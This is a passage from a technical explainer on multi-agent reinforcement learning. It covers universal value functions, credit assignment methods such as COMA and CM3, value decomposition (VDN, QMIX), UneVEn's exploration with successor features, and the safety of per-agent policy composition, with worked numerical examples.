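The threats are much larger than in the cross-test, so the set-up must have changed between the papers, and only comparisons within this table are safe. With both methods, the shared policies did better than the specialists in random landmarks and the mall, worse in the street and equally well in pie-in-the-face. The differences in the first three scenarios exceed the margins of error. Perhaps practice in one of the first two scenarios helps in the other, because bystanders walk between landmarks in both, while the street has its own kind of movement.

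"Equally well" is thus a fair summary overall, but not for the street. The comparison also favours the specialists, which had more training per scenario. Three of the four specialist teams trained for 20,000 episodes each and the fourth for 10,000, while the shared policies had to learn all four scenarios in 20,000 episodes.

The 2020 paper also tested a version labelled "UVFA", which seems to be a set of agents that receive the scenario but have no centralised critic. It scored −6.94 in the mall, almost the same as MAUPG, and somewhat worse than MAUPG in random landmarks (−5.62), the street (−4.34) and pie-in-the-face (−0.19). If that reading is right, the centralised critic helped in three of the four scenarios, but only slightly, which fits the later theory.

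In 2019, Sheikh and Bölöni tested whether agents need the scenario input by training ordinary MADDPG on a mixture of all four scenarios without telling the agents which one they were in. They report that these agents learned less than half as well as MAUPG, with or without MAUPG's replay step. The scenario input therefore helps beyond what mixed training data provides. Without it, the agents also can't know how the reward currently weights threat and distance. Adding the replay step made MAUPG learn faster and perform better.

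### Events that could not have happened

It is a little surprising that the replay step works, because the published algorithm stores some experience under the wrong label. Relabelling a transition is valid only if the environment works the same way under both labels, but the bystanders move differently in each scenario.

Suppose the program records an episode in pie-in-the-face and stores it again with the label "street". It correctly recalculates the reward with the street weights. But the stored next state still shows a bystander leaving the line and heading straight for the VIP, which no one in the street scenario does. The critic learns from this record as if bystanders in the street did behave that way. In general, when a record is relabeled with scenario k, the critic bootstraps from a next state that scenario k might never produce.

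This affects much of the data. Half of the transitions labelled "street" are second copies, made from an episode in whichever scenario came before. If the program picks k with equal probability from all four scenarios, a quarter of those copies do come from the street, so three eighths of the data labelled "street" describes some other scenario. If k always differs from g, half of it does.

The false records may do limited harm, for two reasons. Most of the physics is the same everywhere, so even a mislabelled record correctly shows how a push moves a bodyguard and how standing in the way blocks an attack. That would explain the benefit in the experiments. Also, if crowds on a red carpet look very different from crowds in a street, the false records mostly concern situations that never occur in the street, so their wrong values do no harm there. The records are most harmful when two scenarios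 look alike at one moment and then develop differently. The published ablation compares only replay with no replay, so it can't separate the benefit of extra data from the harm of false transitions. A further test could keep the second copies except those from scenarios with different movement.

A simple correction would be to relabel only what defines the reward. The weights for threat and distance could be a separate input alongside the scenario. The program could then replay a street episode with any weights, and every stored transition would still be a real event from the street.

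### Separate critics for the team and the individual

The method behind the last two columns of the table changes how the bodyguards learn from the two parts of the reward. The team shares the job of protecting the VIP, but each bodyguard is responsible for keeping the right distance. MADDPG adds the two parts and trains each agent's critic on the sum. Sheikh and Bölöni found that learning then swings back and forth between the two aims. Keeping a certain distance from a moving person is easy to learn on its own, but the MADDPG bodyguards were worse at it than bodyguards without a centralised critic in three of the four scenarios. The right weights for the two parts are also hard to find, since every attempt takes a full training run.

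Their alternative has one critic for the team, which all the bodyguards share, and a small critic for each individual:

- Q_team(s, a₁, …, a_N, g) estimates the future threat part of the reward from everyone's observations and actions
- Qᵢ(oᵢ, aᵢ, g) estimates the future distance part from the agent's own observation and action

Each policy is updated to increase the sum of the two. For a similar reason, Agent57 had learned separate values for game points and novelty.

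The method makes learning steadier, but someone still has to decide how much each part of the reward matters. Sheikh and Bölöni count the lack of weights to tune as an advantage, though adding the two directions without weights is the same as giving both parts a weight of one. If the penalty for a wrong distance were ten times as large, the bodyguards would give distance more priority, just as before.

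The table makes separate critics look more effective than they are, because the improved method also includes two techniques from single-agent learning. It trains two copies of the team critic and uses the lower estimate to counter overestimation, and it replays transitions with large errors more often. In the mall, separate critics alone raised the score of the shared policies from −6.97 to −5.98, and adding the two techniques raised it to −3.85. The two techniques also produced most of the gain in the street. In random landmarks, however, separate critics alone scored −3.54, better than the full method.

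Sharing the team critic also saves memory. In MADDPG, every agent has its own critic, and every critic receives inputs from all the agents, so the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of agents. With one team critic, the number grows in proportion to the number of agents. By Sheikh and Bölöni's count, the new method needs no more parameters for 25 agents than MADDPG needs for 10.

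### Scenarios without a label

In all these experiments, the bodyguards were tested only in the four scenarios they had trained in, with new random starting conditions. *Universal Policies to Learn Them All* says that it does not deal with unknown scenarios. The form of the input would also make them difficult to handle. Each scenario is a *one-hot* vector, a list of four numbers in which a single 1 marks the scenario, such as (0, 0, 1, 0) for the street. Like the arbitrary goal labels discussed earlier, these vectors don't show which scenarios are alike. A new scenario, such as a railway station, would need a fifth number, and the networks would have no trained weights for it.

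MAUPG therefore uses the UVFA to store several known solutions in one set of networks, not to work out new ones. To estimate values for a railway station, the networks would need a description that relates it to familiar places, such as how fast people walk, how often they change direction and how many of them take an interest in the VIP. Nikulski and colleagues used similar numbers to describe changes in an environment for a single agent. A new scenario described this way could at least lie between scenarios the team has practised, though the bodyguards would still have to find out the numbers when they arrive.

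## Agents with different goals, and who deserves credit for what

The bodyguards all worked on the same scenario, whereas drivers on a motorway have separate destinations and can often reach them only if others let them change lanes. A UVFA can take each driver's goal as input, but it also has to account for actions that delay one driver slightly and help another a lot.

A *multi-goal Markov game* describes such cases. Agent n has a goal gₙ and a policy πₙ(aₙ | oₙ, gₙ), which gives the probability of each action. As before, the next state depends on the joint action. All agents have the same reward function, but each agent's own goal enters it:

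rₙ = R(s, a₁, …, a_N, gₙ)

The agents aim to maximise the sum of their expected discounted rewards, so an agent should accept a loss if it brings another agent a larger gain.

### Two cars that have to cross

Car A is in the left lane and has to move to the right one, while car B is in the right lane and has to move to the left one. Each car can leave a gap in its lane for the other or close up to the vehicle in front. Suppose that reaching the goal lane earns 10 points and leaving a gap costs 1 point in lost time. The rewards are then:

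| | B leaves a gap | B closes up |
|---|---|---|
| **A leaves a gap** | A: 9, B: 9 | A: −1, B: 10 |
| **A closes up** | A: 10, B: −1 | A: 0, B: 0 |

Whatever B does, A earns one more point by closing up, and the same holds for B. If each car learns only from its own reward, both close up and neither changes lane. The sum of their rewards is highest, at 18, when both leave a gap.

Now suppose the cars learn from the sum, and each currently chooses either action half the time, so the sum averages 9. In one attempt, A leaves a gap and B closes up, which also gives 9. Because this result matches the average, neither car changes its behaviour. Yet A's gap raised the sum by 9, and B's closing up lowered it by 9. These effects cancel, so a single value for the joint goal doesn't show either of them. Working out each agent's contribution is the *credit assignment* problem.

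### Changing one action at a time

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, addressed this problem for teams with a shared reward. Their method, COMA, builds on *difference rewards*, which Amato explains as the team's reward minus the reward it would have received without the agent. Computing these directly usually takes a simulator that can replay each moment with a different action, and someone has to choose that action. COMA uses a centralised critic instead. For agent m, it calculates

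Aₘ = Q(s, a₁, …, a_N) − average over aₘ′ of Q(s, a₁, …, aₘ′, …, a_N)

The average covers all the actions agent m could have taken, weighted by their probabilities under its policy, with the other agents' actions held fixed. The result is called an *advantage*, and training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. In the attempt above, A's advantage is 9 − (9 + 0)/2 = 4.5, and B's is 9 − (18 + 9)/2 = −4.5, so A becomes more likely to leave a gap and B less likely to close up.

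Subtracting the average reduces the noise in the policy update. It doesn't change the update's expected value, because the average doesn't depend on the action agent m took. Foerster and colleagues tested how much this helps in small StarCraft battles, where a separate policy with a narrow field of view controlled each unit. COMA won 87%, 81%, 82% and 47% of the battles in four match-ups. With the ordinary baseline V(s), which is the same for every agent, it won 83%, 71%, 76% and 39%. In the hardest match-up, a simple hand-written strategy won 63%, more than either.

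### Credit between each action and each goal

COMA can also handle separate goals if its critic receives all of them as input and estimates the total reward. But the number of goal combinations, like the number of joint actions, grows exponentially with the number of agents.

Yang, Nakhaei and colleagues (2020), in *CM3*, a paper first posted in 2018, evaluate each goal separately. Their *credit function* estimates the return for agent n's goal after a given action of agent m:

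Qₙ(s, aₘ) = E[ R₀ + γ · R₁ + γ² · R₂ + … ], given that agent m takes action aₘ in state s

Here R₀, R₁ and so on are the successive rewards for goal gₙ. The average E covers the other agents' first actions as well as everything that happens later. The credit function satisfies a Bellman equation,

Qₙ(s, aₘ) = E[ R(s, a₁, …, a_N, gₙ) + γ · Qₙ(s′, aₘ′) ]

where aₘ′ is agent m's next action, so a network can learn it by bootstrapping. In the lane example, its values are:

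| Action | Return for A's goal | Return for B's goal |
|---|---|---|
| **A leaves a gap** | 4 | 9.5 |
| **A closes up** | 5 | −0.5 |
| **B leaves a gap** | 9.5 | 4 |
| **B closes up** | −0.5 | 5 |

The first two rows show that A's gap costs A one point and brings B ten.

The policy update adds up the effects on all the goals:

∇J = E[ sum over m and n of ∇log πₘ(aₘ | oₘ, gₘ) · Aₙₘ ]

Aₙₘ = Qₙ(s, a₁, …, a_N) − average over aₘ′ of Qₙ(s, aₘ′)

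Moving the policy's parameters in the direction of the factor ∇log πₘ makes the chosen action more likely. A second critic computes the first term of Aₙₘ by evaluating the joint action for goal n.

With exact values, this formula doesn't separate the agents' contributions, because Aₙₘ for a given goal is the same for every agent. Averaging Qₙ(s, aₘ′) over agent m's actions gives the expected return for goal n, Vₙ(s), whichever agent m is. The proof in *CM3* relies on this fact. In the attempt where only A left a gap, Aₙₘ is −1 − 4.5 = −5.5 for A's goal and 10 − 4.5 = 5.5 for B's goal. These sum to zero, so again neither car learns anything from this attempt.

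The update is still correct over many attempts. For example, when B also leaves a gap, the sum is 9 above average and A's gap gets the credit. But COMA gets useful information from every attempt. The credit function could too if it also replaced the first term. A's gap would then score (4 − 4.5) + (9.5 − 4.5) = 4.5, the same as with COMA.

The return for A's goal also depends on what B does, which depends on B's own goal, such as staying in its lane. In the lane-changing experiments, the joint-action critic therefore received the other car's goal too. In the other experiments it received only goal n, so it had to average over the other agents' possible goals.

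### Learning to drive before learning to give way

Agents that have not yet learned to reach their own goals rarely get into situations where giving way matters. Yang and colleagues therefore divide training into two stages:

1. A single agent practises alone with randomly chosen goals. It learns a policy and a critic Q(s, a, g), which is an ordinary goal-conditioned value function.
2. All the agents enter the environment with copies of the trained policy. A new group of layers takes in each agent's observations of the others and feeds its output into one of the policy's existing layers. The program widens two copies of the critic in a similar way, one to become the joint-action critic and the other the credit function.

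The first stage needs far less experience than the second, and it makes cooperation easier to discover by chance. In *CM3*'s example, two agents start at opposite ends of a narrow grid and have to swap places. Each has learned alone to walk straight ahead, so they meet in the middle. But most steps in a successful swap are still straight ahead, and the agents only need to add a sidestep. If half of their actions are random, they are about 380 times as likely to find the best solution as agents that always act at random.

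### Navigation, lane changes and Checkers

Yang and colleagues compared CM3 with three other methods, using three training runs for each. In *independent actor-critic*, each agent learns its own policy and value function from its own observations and rewards. COMA received the total reward and all the goals. QMIX combines the agents' separate values into a value for the team.

In the navigation tasks, two or four agents had to reach assigned targets on routes that crossed or merged. CM3 reached its final performance more than 15,000 episodes sooner than the independent agents, even counting its 1,000 episodes of single-agent training. COMA and QMIX settled on worse behaviour. The independent agents eventually did as well as CM3 because each received a reward after every step based on its distance from its target, which gave it a clear measure of its progress. Each agent in a collision also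 lost a point, so avoiding collisions improved its own reward. Credit assignment matters much less when each agent's reward already reflects most of the effects of its own actions.

Lane changing was harder because the cars received most of their reward only at the end of the road. Two cars started on an empty four-lane road and usually had to cross paths to reach their goal lanes. CM3 and QMIX did equally well, within the margin of error, while COMA and the independent agents learned to drive straight ahead.

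Yang and colleagues then tested the trained cars in heavy traffic. Each car could earn up to 10 points and lost points for ending up away from its goal lane. If the deduction is proportional to the distance as a share of the road's width, two cars that stay in their lanes earn the totals in the last column.

| Starting lanes → goal lanes | CM3 | Independent | COMA | Staying in lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
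| **1 and 2 → 3 and 0** | 16.17 | 11.40 | 10.00 | 10 |
| **1 and 2 → 2 and 1** | 15.85 | 14.32 | 15.00 | 15 |
| **0 and 1 → 3 and 2** | 16.35 | 9.73 | 8.10 | 10 |

COMA's scores in the first two rows are exactly what cars would get by never changing lane. CM3 did much better where the goals were further away. But when the cars only had to swap neighbouring lanes, it scored less than a point above what they would get by staying in their lanes, so the cars can't have completed the swap reliably.

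The Checkers game has 24 red and yellow squares, which disappear when an agent steps on them. One agent gains 1 point for red and loses 0.5 for yellow, and the other agent's rewards are reversed. To reach the maximum total of 24, each agent must collect only the colour that earns it points, which also clears the way for the other. CM3 reached this total about 10,000 episodes sooner than COMA and QMIX. The independent agents did worst, since a move that clears the other agent's path may bring them no immediate reward.

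Yang and colleagues also removed parts of CM3 to see what each contributed. Without solo practice, the full networks learned much more slowly and less steadily in every task. In a second version, which used an ordinary value function Vₙ(s) instead of the credit function, the agents quickly learned to reach their own goals, but they often collided and could not keep up cooperative behaviour.

Yang and colleagues take the second result as clear evidence that agents need the credit function. But the two versions use the same formula when the values are exact, so the difference must come from errors in the learned values. The credit function may have estimated the baseline more accurately in these tasks.

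### Which rewards an agent should learn from

Choosing whether to train agents on their individual rewards or on the sum is still a problem. Le and Ta (2026), in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, propose a compromise. Each agent learns from everyone's rewards, but ignores those it could not yet have affected. When a car brakes, for example, a car far behind it isn't affected for several seconds, so the rewards that second car receives in the meantime only add noise to the braking car's learning. Le and Ta prove that leaving out such rewards doesn't change the average policy update.

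The agents have to learn who can affect whom. One network predicts agent j's action from j's own state, and a second predicts the same action from j's state and the change in agent i's state. If the second prediction is clearly more certain, the program treats j as affecting i.

Le and Ta tested this in *level-based foraging*, where some items are too heavy for one agent to collect alone. With independently trained critics, the method scored 0.89, compared with 0.66 for individual rewards and 0.68 for the sum. With centralised critics, it scored 0.85, compared with 0.58 and 0.77. The method did not improve results in SMAClite, a simplified StarCraft benchmark. Le and Ta note that it may fail when agents affect each other more through their positions than through their actions.

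Credit is also hard to assign when several agents are needed at once. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of three agents who carry a fridge while a fourth does nothing. If any of the three lets go, the fridge may fall, so a method that changes one agent's action at a time could give each of them credit for the whole job. The paper's method therefore also compares the results of changing a whole group's actions. *Credit Assignment and Efficient Exploration based on Influence Scope* (2025) instead divides each agent's goal into a part that other agents can also influence and a part specific to that agent. An agent receives credit for the shared part only if its action can affect that part.

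### Knowing when not to cooperate

CM3 assumes that someone assigns the goals, and that the agents care about everyone's success. An agent that meets a stranger may know neither what the stranger wants nor whether their goals are compatible. Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026), in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, studied this case. They define the goals *worth pursuing* as

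G* = G_own ∩ ( G_teammates ∪ G_solo )

G_own contains the goals that reward the agent, G_teammates those that reward at least one teammate, and G_solo those that one agent can achieve alone. Suppose an agent wants apples and plums, its teammate wants apples and oranges, and large fruit takes two agents to collect. The agent should pursue apples of any size and small plums, but not large plums, because the teammate has no reason to help collect them.

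The GRILL method separates learning how to reach a goal from learning which goal to choose. The best way to collect an apple is much the same for every agent, so GRILL learns it by imitation. An encoder network assigns a label to each stretch of recorded behaviour, and a policy learns to reproduce the actions from the observations and the label. This training does not use the agents' real goals. A second policy, the only part that depends on which agent has which goals, then learns by reinforcement which label to choose, given the situation and a noisy signal of the teammate's goals.

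Taylor-Davies and colleagues compared GRILL with three other methods in two small grid worlds, using 20 training runs for each. In the first, two agents could earn 1 point by meeting in a corner they both wanted, or an agent could earn 0.2 points alone in the centre. All the methods did about equally well when the agents had at least one goal in common. When they had none, agents using each method sometimes went to a corner and waited for a partner with no reason to come. Agents using a standard learning algorithm chose the centre less than 30% of the time.

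GRILL had a much larger advantage in the second world, a foraging task with three kinds of fruit. Over 90% of the goals it pursued were worthwhile, whether the agents shared all, some or none of their goals. The other methods also tried to collect fruit that would earn them nothing. But GRILL was too cautious, and missed opportunities to collect large fruit together slightly more often than the other methods did.

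A version called GRILL-M also learned to predict the teammate's actions. This raised the average return by only 5.5% when the signal of the teammate's goals was fairly clear, but by 95.2% when the signal was very noisy and by 142.6% when there was none. The teammate's behaviour can thus partly make up for missing information about its goals. The experiments covered only pairs of agents that could see the whole grid, and GRILL needed recordings of competent behaviour to start.

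### Inferring teams and goals from behaviour

An observer can also use a goal-conditioned policy to infer what others are trying to do. The policy gives the probability of each action for a given goal, so an observed action is evidence for the goals that make it likely. *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition* (Thomas, Ramos and Meneguzzi, 2026) extended this idea to groups in which the observer doesn't know who is working with whom.

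They trained one policy whose input includes a team T and a goal g. The observer then scores every possible pair of team and goal by

S(T, g) = sum over all steps and all agents i in T of log π(aᵢ | s, T, g)

The policy also receives the actions of teammates who come earlier in a fixed order. Suppose an agent picks up a block, and the policy gives this action a probability of 0.8 if the goal is to build one tower and 0.1 if the goal is to build another. The first goal's score then falls by 0.22 and the second's by 2.30. The score of a complete explanation, which assigns every agent to a team and every team to a goal, is the sum of its teams' scores.

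In the test, four agents worked in two teams of two, and each team stacked its own set of seven blocks. There were six ways to assign the agents to the two sets and 1,092 possible towers for each team, which gives 6 × 1,092² = 7,154,784 explanations. To avoid building them all, the observer adds up the two teams' best scores for each assignment of agents. If the total is lower than the scores of the ten best explanations found so far, it can skip that assignment.

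Agents following the policy completed both towers in 98.44% of episodes, so it was a good model of the task. The observer identified the teams after 1.6 steps on average and had found the correct teams and goals by the end of every recording. However, it needed 6.4 to 7.2 steps to find both, and the recordings lasted only 7.0 to 8.4 steps on average, so the towers were almost finished by then.

At the last step, the search built 10 complete explanations instead of more than 7 million, with the same result. The total running time fell by a factor of only 2.43 to 2.91, because the policy still had to score many individual team-goal pairs.

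Thomas and colleagues used only five recordings at each of four levels of random noise in the actions. Each team also had its own set of blocks, so it was easy to tell which team an agent belonged to from the blocks it handled. The search requires each team's score to be independent of the other teams' goals. That suits teams with separate blocks, but it would be a poor model of the two cars, since A leaves a gap because B wants to change lanes.

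## Practising related tasks so that a team learns to coordinate

In the lane-changing example, each gap raised the cars' total reward by 9 points, whatever the other car did, but some actions help only if a partner matches them. For example, two hunters may be able to catch an animal only by striking at the same moment, while a hunter who strikes alone gets hurt. While both act at random, most attempts fail, so the hunters learn not to try. In "UneVEn", short for universal value exploration, Gupta and colleagues addressed this by letting a team practise easier versions of its task alongside the real one. Their method builds on a simple way of dividing a team's value among its members.

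### A team value that each agent can maximise alone

A large team has far too many joint actions to compare at every step. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, proposed a method known as VDN. It learns one *utility* for each agent and adds them up:

Q_total = Q₁(o₁, a₁) + Q₂(o₂, a₂) + … + Q_N(o_N, a_N)

Here oᵢ is everything agent i has observed so far. The program trains the sum by Q-learning on the team's shared reward, so nobody has to decide each agent's share. After training, each agent takes the action with its own highest utility. Because the total is a sum, these separate choices also give the highest total, and ten agents with four actions each need to check only 40 utilities in all. In the lane-changing example, utilities of 9 for leaving a gap and 0 for closing up reproduce all four totals exactly.

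Sunehag and colleagues tested VDN in two-player mazes, where it did better than either a single learner controlling both players or a separate learner for each. The single learner sometimes left one player "lazy". Once the first player had learned something useful, the second player's exploration mostly lowered the reward, so the second player learned to do nothing. Separate learners received rewards for things their partner had done out of sight, so they could learn little about their own actions from those rewards.

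A sum can't represent every team value, however. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with a game in which the first agent chooses between a safe option, which always pays 7, and a second game with these rewards:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 0 | 1 |
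| **Agent 1 plays B** | 1 | 8 |

The best plan is to enter the second game and earn 8. In that game, changing one agent's action from A to B adds 1 if the other plays A and 7 if the other plays B, but a sum must add the same amount in both cases. The sum that fits the table best gives 6.5 for the best outcome. In the experiment, VDN learned a value of 6.51 for that outcome, so it took the guaranteed 7.

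Rashid and colleagues' own method, QMIX, replaces the sum with a more flexible function:

Q_total = f(Q₁, …, Q_N; s)

The only restriction is that f must be *monotonic*, meaning that raising one agent's utility never lowers the total. This is enough to let each agent choose by its own utility. The function f is a small network with no negative weights, and a second network computes those weights from the full state. Both networks are needed only during training. QMIX learned the correct value of 8 and entered the second game.

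In that game, B is the better action for each agent whatever the other does. QMIX can't represent all the values correctly if an agent's best action depends on what its teammates do at the same moment. It may still find the best joint action then, but it isn't guaranteed to.

### Why the hunters learn not to hunt

In an example from Gupta and colleagues, two hunters stand next to their prey. Each can move left, move right or try to catch it. A joint catch earns the team a reward of r, a lone attempt brings a penalty of p, and either ends the episode. If both hunters move, they receive no reward and the episode continues.

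Let π be the probability that the partner tries to catch. (Elsewhere π stands for a whole policy.) A hunter who tries to catch receives r·π − p·(1 − π) on average. A hunter who moves receives −p·π, because the partner may be trying alone. With r = 1 and p = 2, the averages are:

| Partner's chance of trying | Try to catch | Move |
|---|---|---|
| **1/3** | −1.00 | −0.67 |
| **0.4** | −0.80 | −0.80 |
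| **0.5** | −0.50 | −1.00 |

When VDN fits its utilities to this experience, they rank a hunter's actions in the same order as these averages. At the start of training, both hunters choose among their three actions at random, so π = 1/3 and moving looks better than catching. The hunters then try to catch less often, which lowers π and makes catching look worse. Researchers call this *relative overgeneralisation*, in which an agent judges an action by its average result with a badly behaved partner, although it is the best action with a good partner.

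In general, catching looks worse than moving when

r < p · (1/π − 2) + c

The term c reflects what the hunters might still earn later if they move and the episode continues. It is close to zero early in training and makes the problem harder as it grows. With c = 0 and random actions, the hunters fail whenever p is greater than r. With r = 1 and p = 2, they stop failing once π, the probability that the partner tries to catch, passes 0.4. If the partner tries more than half the time, no penalty is large enough to make them fail. QMIX can fail in the same way, because a hunter should catch if the partner catches and move if the partner moves.

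Suppose the penalty were only 0.5. With random partners, trying to catch would earn 0 on average and moving would earn −0.17, so the hunters would learn to catch. If they followed this easier task's policy in a tenth of their attempts and acted at random in the rest, π would be 0.1 + 0.9/3 = 0.4, exactly the threshold for the harder task. They need less practice than this, because both hunters try to catch together in the practice attempts, which makes joint catches more common than the formula assumes. A least-squares fit of VDN's utilities favours catching once practice makes up more than one attempt in 16.

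### Successor features for a team

UneVEn generates the easier tasks by changing the reward weights. The hunters' reward has two features, one for a joint catch and one for a lone attempt, and the target task has the weights (1, −2). At the start of each episode, the program creates several related tasks by adding random noise to these weights. One might have the weights (1.2, −0.7).

To learn all these tasks from the same experience, Gupta and colleagues gave each agent its own successor features and added them up as VDN adds utilities:

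Q_total = ( ψ₁(o₁, a₁, z₁) + … + ψ_N(o_N, a_N, z_N) ) · w

As in a USFA, w is the task and zᵢ identifies agent i's policy. Training also works as before, except that the team's sum replaces a single agent's successor features. One stored transition can therefore update the policies for the target task and all the related tasks.

The agents act on the target task with a probability that rises from 0.3 to 1 during the first part of training. Otherwise, they act on the related tasks. Gupta and colleagues tried two ways of choosing among these. In the *uniform* version, the team follows one randomly chosen related task for a whole episode. In the *greedy* version, each agent takes, at every step, the action with the highest value under any of the tasks, including the target. Tasks the team has already solved tend to have the highest values, so this version mostly explores behaviour that works.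 A task can also have a high value because the noise made its rewards larger.

Generalised policy improvement, which compares stored policies on a new task, would normally be impractical for a team. With eight agents and seven tasks (the target and six related ones), there are 7⁸, or about 5.8 million, ways to assign policies to agents. But each term of the sum contains only one agent's action and policy, so the highest total is the sum of the highest individual terms:

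max over all z and a of Q_total = (max over z₁ and a₁ of ψ₁ · w) + … + (max over z_N and a_N of ψ_N · w)

Each agent can compare its own seven policies and ignore its teammates' choices, which takes 56 comparisons of policies in total.

This doesn't work if QMIX's function mixes the features. Suppose the team's first feature is the square of the agents' summed contributions, which is monotonic for positive numbers, and the second is an ordinary sum. The features have weights of 1 and −3. Each of two agents can contribute 2 to the first feature and 1 to the second, or do nothing. Using only its own features, each agent calculates the value of acting as 2 − 3 = −1, so both do nothing and the team gets 0. If both acted, the team would get 4² − 3 · 2 = 10.

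A program could instead apply the weights first and then mix the resulting utilities. It would have to learn the team's value for each task directly, as a UVFA does, and couldn't evaluate a stored policy on a new task with a dot product. Gupta and colleagues suggest this as a way to combine related tasks with QMIX, although this means giving up generalised policy improvement.

### From a matrix game to StarCraft

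Gupta and colleagues compared UneVEn with seven other methods that learn values, with six training runs each. The first test was a game of ten joint decisions for two agents. The first decision determined whether the team could earn up to 13 or only 10. The greedy version of UneVEn learned to earn the maximum within 35,000 steps. The other methods often settled on the wrong first decision early and rarely recovered.

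The main test put eight predators and three prey on a 10 by 10 grid. Each predator saw only the 5 by 5 area around it. Catching a prey gave a reward of 1 and required at least three neighbouring predators to try at the same time. If only one or two tried, the team received a penalty of p.

Very small penalties cause failure here because coordinated attempts are rare. If three predators surround a prey and each tries one time in six, the one-step calculation used for the hunters gives a limit of p = 1/24, or about 0.04. In the experiments, VDN started failing at a penalty between 0.004 and 0.008. The real task is harder than the calculation assumes, partly because predators can make failed attempts when no teammate is near, and because an attempt doesn't end the episode.

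Without a penalty, VDN, QMIX and several newer methods learned the task. With a penalty of 0.004, VDN still learned it but QMIX did not. At 0.008, 0.012 and 0.016, only UneVEn succeeded. *Weighted QMIX* (2020), which gives good joint actions more weight in training, was among the methods that failed. To find those actions, it first has to learn an unrestricted value for joint actions, and random exploration provides few successful examples. The results of the uniform version of UneVEn varied widely between runs at the highest penalty, probably because it sometimes spent whole episodes on related tasks that were harder than the target.

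In the ablations, agents failed at the two highest penalties when they learned about the related tasks but always acted on the target task. The team therefore has to act on the easier tasks to produce useful experience, not just learn their values. Generalised policy improvement helped in some cases and never made the results clearly worse.

Gupta and colleagues also trained teams with a penalty of 0.004 and tested them with much larger penalties, without further learning. VDN, Weighted QMIX and a third method had learned the training task but did badly in the test because they had not learned to avoid failed attempts. UneVEn's greedy version made about 1.75 failed attempts per episode at a penalty of 0.2 and 1.2 at 0.5. These counts are based on the assumption that it caught all three prey, in which case it earned about 2.65 and 2.4 out of a possible 3.

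The other methods had no input for the size of the penalty, while UneVEn could take the new weight as an input. It had probably also trained on penalties near 0.2, because the noise that generated its related tasks had a spread of 0.1 or 0.2. In a further test with a penalty of 1.0, well outside that range, the team still made only about 1.2 failed attempts per episode and earned a reward of about 1.8.

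In StarCraft battles, the standard reward counts damage to the enemy and ignores the team's own losses. When losses counted half as much as damage to the enemy, VDN and QMIX won almost every battle on the tested maps, and UneVEn learned slightly more slowly but matched them. When losses counted in full, VDN, QMIX and the newer methods failed on many maps, while UneVEn with greedy exploration did best on all the maps tested. Practising related tasks therefore helps only if the original task's reward discourages coordination.

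### What the designer has to know

UneVEn must be given the features and the target weights. This is a strong assumption, because a feature that counts failed joint attempts already identifies the source of the trouble. Gupta and colleagues cite work showing that an agent can learn both the features and the weights from several tasks, but they did not test this with UneVEn. They also did not compare UneVEn with a simpler use of the same knowledge, such as training without a penalty and then increasing the penalty step by step.

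The amount of noise also affects how many related tasks are easy enough to learn. If the hunters' weights are (1, −2) and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, only about one related task in 5,000 has a penalty smaller than its reward, so the team would hardly ever draw a task it can learn from random behaviour. With a standard deviation of 0.5, about 8% would qualify. In the predator experiments, the noise was much larger than the target penalties, so easy tasks were common. If failed attempts were a feature with a weight of −0.016, more than 40% of the related tasks would have rewarded them. A different target task might need a different amount of noise.

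Successor features also give the network more to learn, because it has to predict one number per feature for each action, while Q-learning predicts only one number per action. The related tasks must share some of their best joint actions with the target task. Practice at catching prey would not help if the harder task required a different formation.

### When agents choose their policies separately

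Later methods use successor features mainly to let trained teams take on new tasks. In a common approach, each agent applies generalised policy improvement to its own stored policies, as in *Knowledge Transfer in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement* (2024). With a single agent, the resulting policy is guaranteed never to be worse than the best stored policy, but Zhao and Li (2026) proved in *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* that this guarantee doesn't carry over to teams.

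In the counterexample, two agents each make two decisions. They continue in situation X if their first actions match and in situation Y if they differ. Each agent's reward depends only on the situation and its own action. The better of two stored policies leads to Y and earns 287 in total.

| | Stored policy | Expected after choosing separately | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | 134 | 134 | 93 |
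| **Agent 2** | 153 | 175 | 175 |
| **Total** | 287 | 309 | 268 |

Agent 2 finds that it would earn more in X, so it changes its first action. Agent 1 keeps its action because it expects to reach Y, where it would earn 134. They end up in X, and the team earns less than it would have with the stored policy. The best possible total is 321.

Zhao and Li attribute the failure to outdated values, since agent 1's estimate is based on how its partner used to behave. The failure also depends on agent 2 considering only its own reward. If agent 2 had counted agent 1's reward too, it would have expected the total to fall to 244 and kept its original action. UneVEn trains its utilities on the team's total reward, so the counterexample doesn't apply to it directly. But those utilities still depend on how teammates behaved in the training data, and the exact equation for the sum doesn't correct outdated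 estimates.

One safe alternative is for the whole team to switch together between stored joint policies. Zhao and Li proved that, if the values are exact, this never does worse than any one of those policies. However, the team can't combine one agent's behaviour from one policy with another agent's behaviour from a second. Agents can safely choose policies separately if no agent affects another's transitions or rewards, but then they hardly need to coordinate.

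Zhao and Li's method, MA-USFA, has two parts. The first predicts each agent's successor features, with its teammates' task weights as an additional input. The second is a small network that takes the joint state as input and selects which stored policy each agent should follow. Both are trained on many tasks before deployment, so the method needs no further training for a new set of task weights.

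The experiment used two agents that collected resources on a grid. When both headed for the same square, they collided with a certain probability. The table shows the team's reward in a task where the agents' best areas overlapped.

| Chance of collision | Team switches together | Agents choose separately | MA-USFA | Retrained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 31.5 | 38.8 | 38.4 | 37.6 |
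| **50%** | 31.3 | 21.0 | 30.9 | 31.1 |
| **100%** | 31.2 | 7.1 | 31.2 | 30.3 |

MA-USFA came close to the better of the two simple rules in every row, but didn't always match it. When the best areas were separate, MA-USFA and agents that chose separately both scored about 38, while agents that switched together scored about 23. Some of the decline in the third column came from collisions rather than outdated values. Agents lost points for colliding, but collisions were not among the features, so the stored successor features couldn't predict those losses. The learned second part could predict them because it was trained on the full reward.

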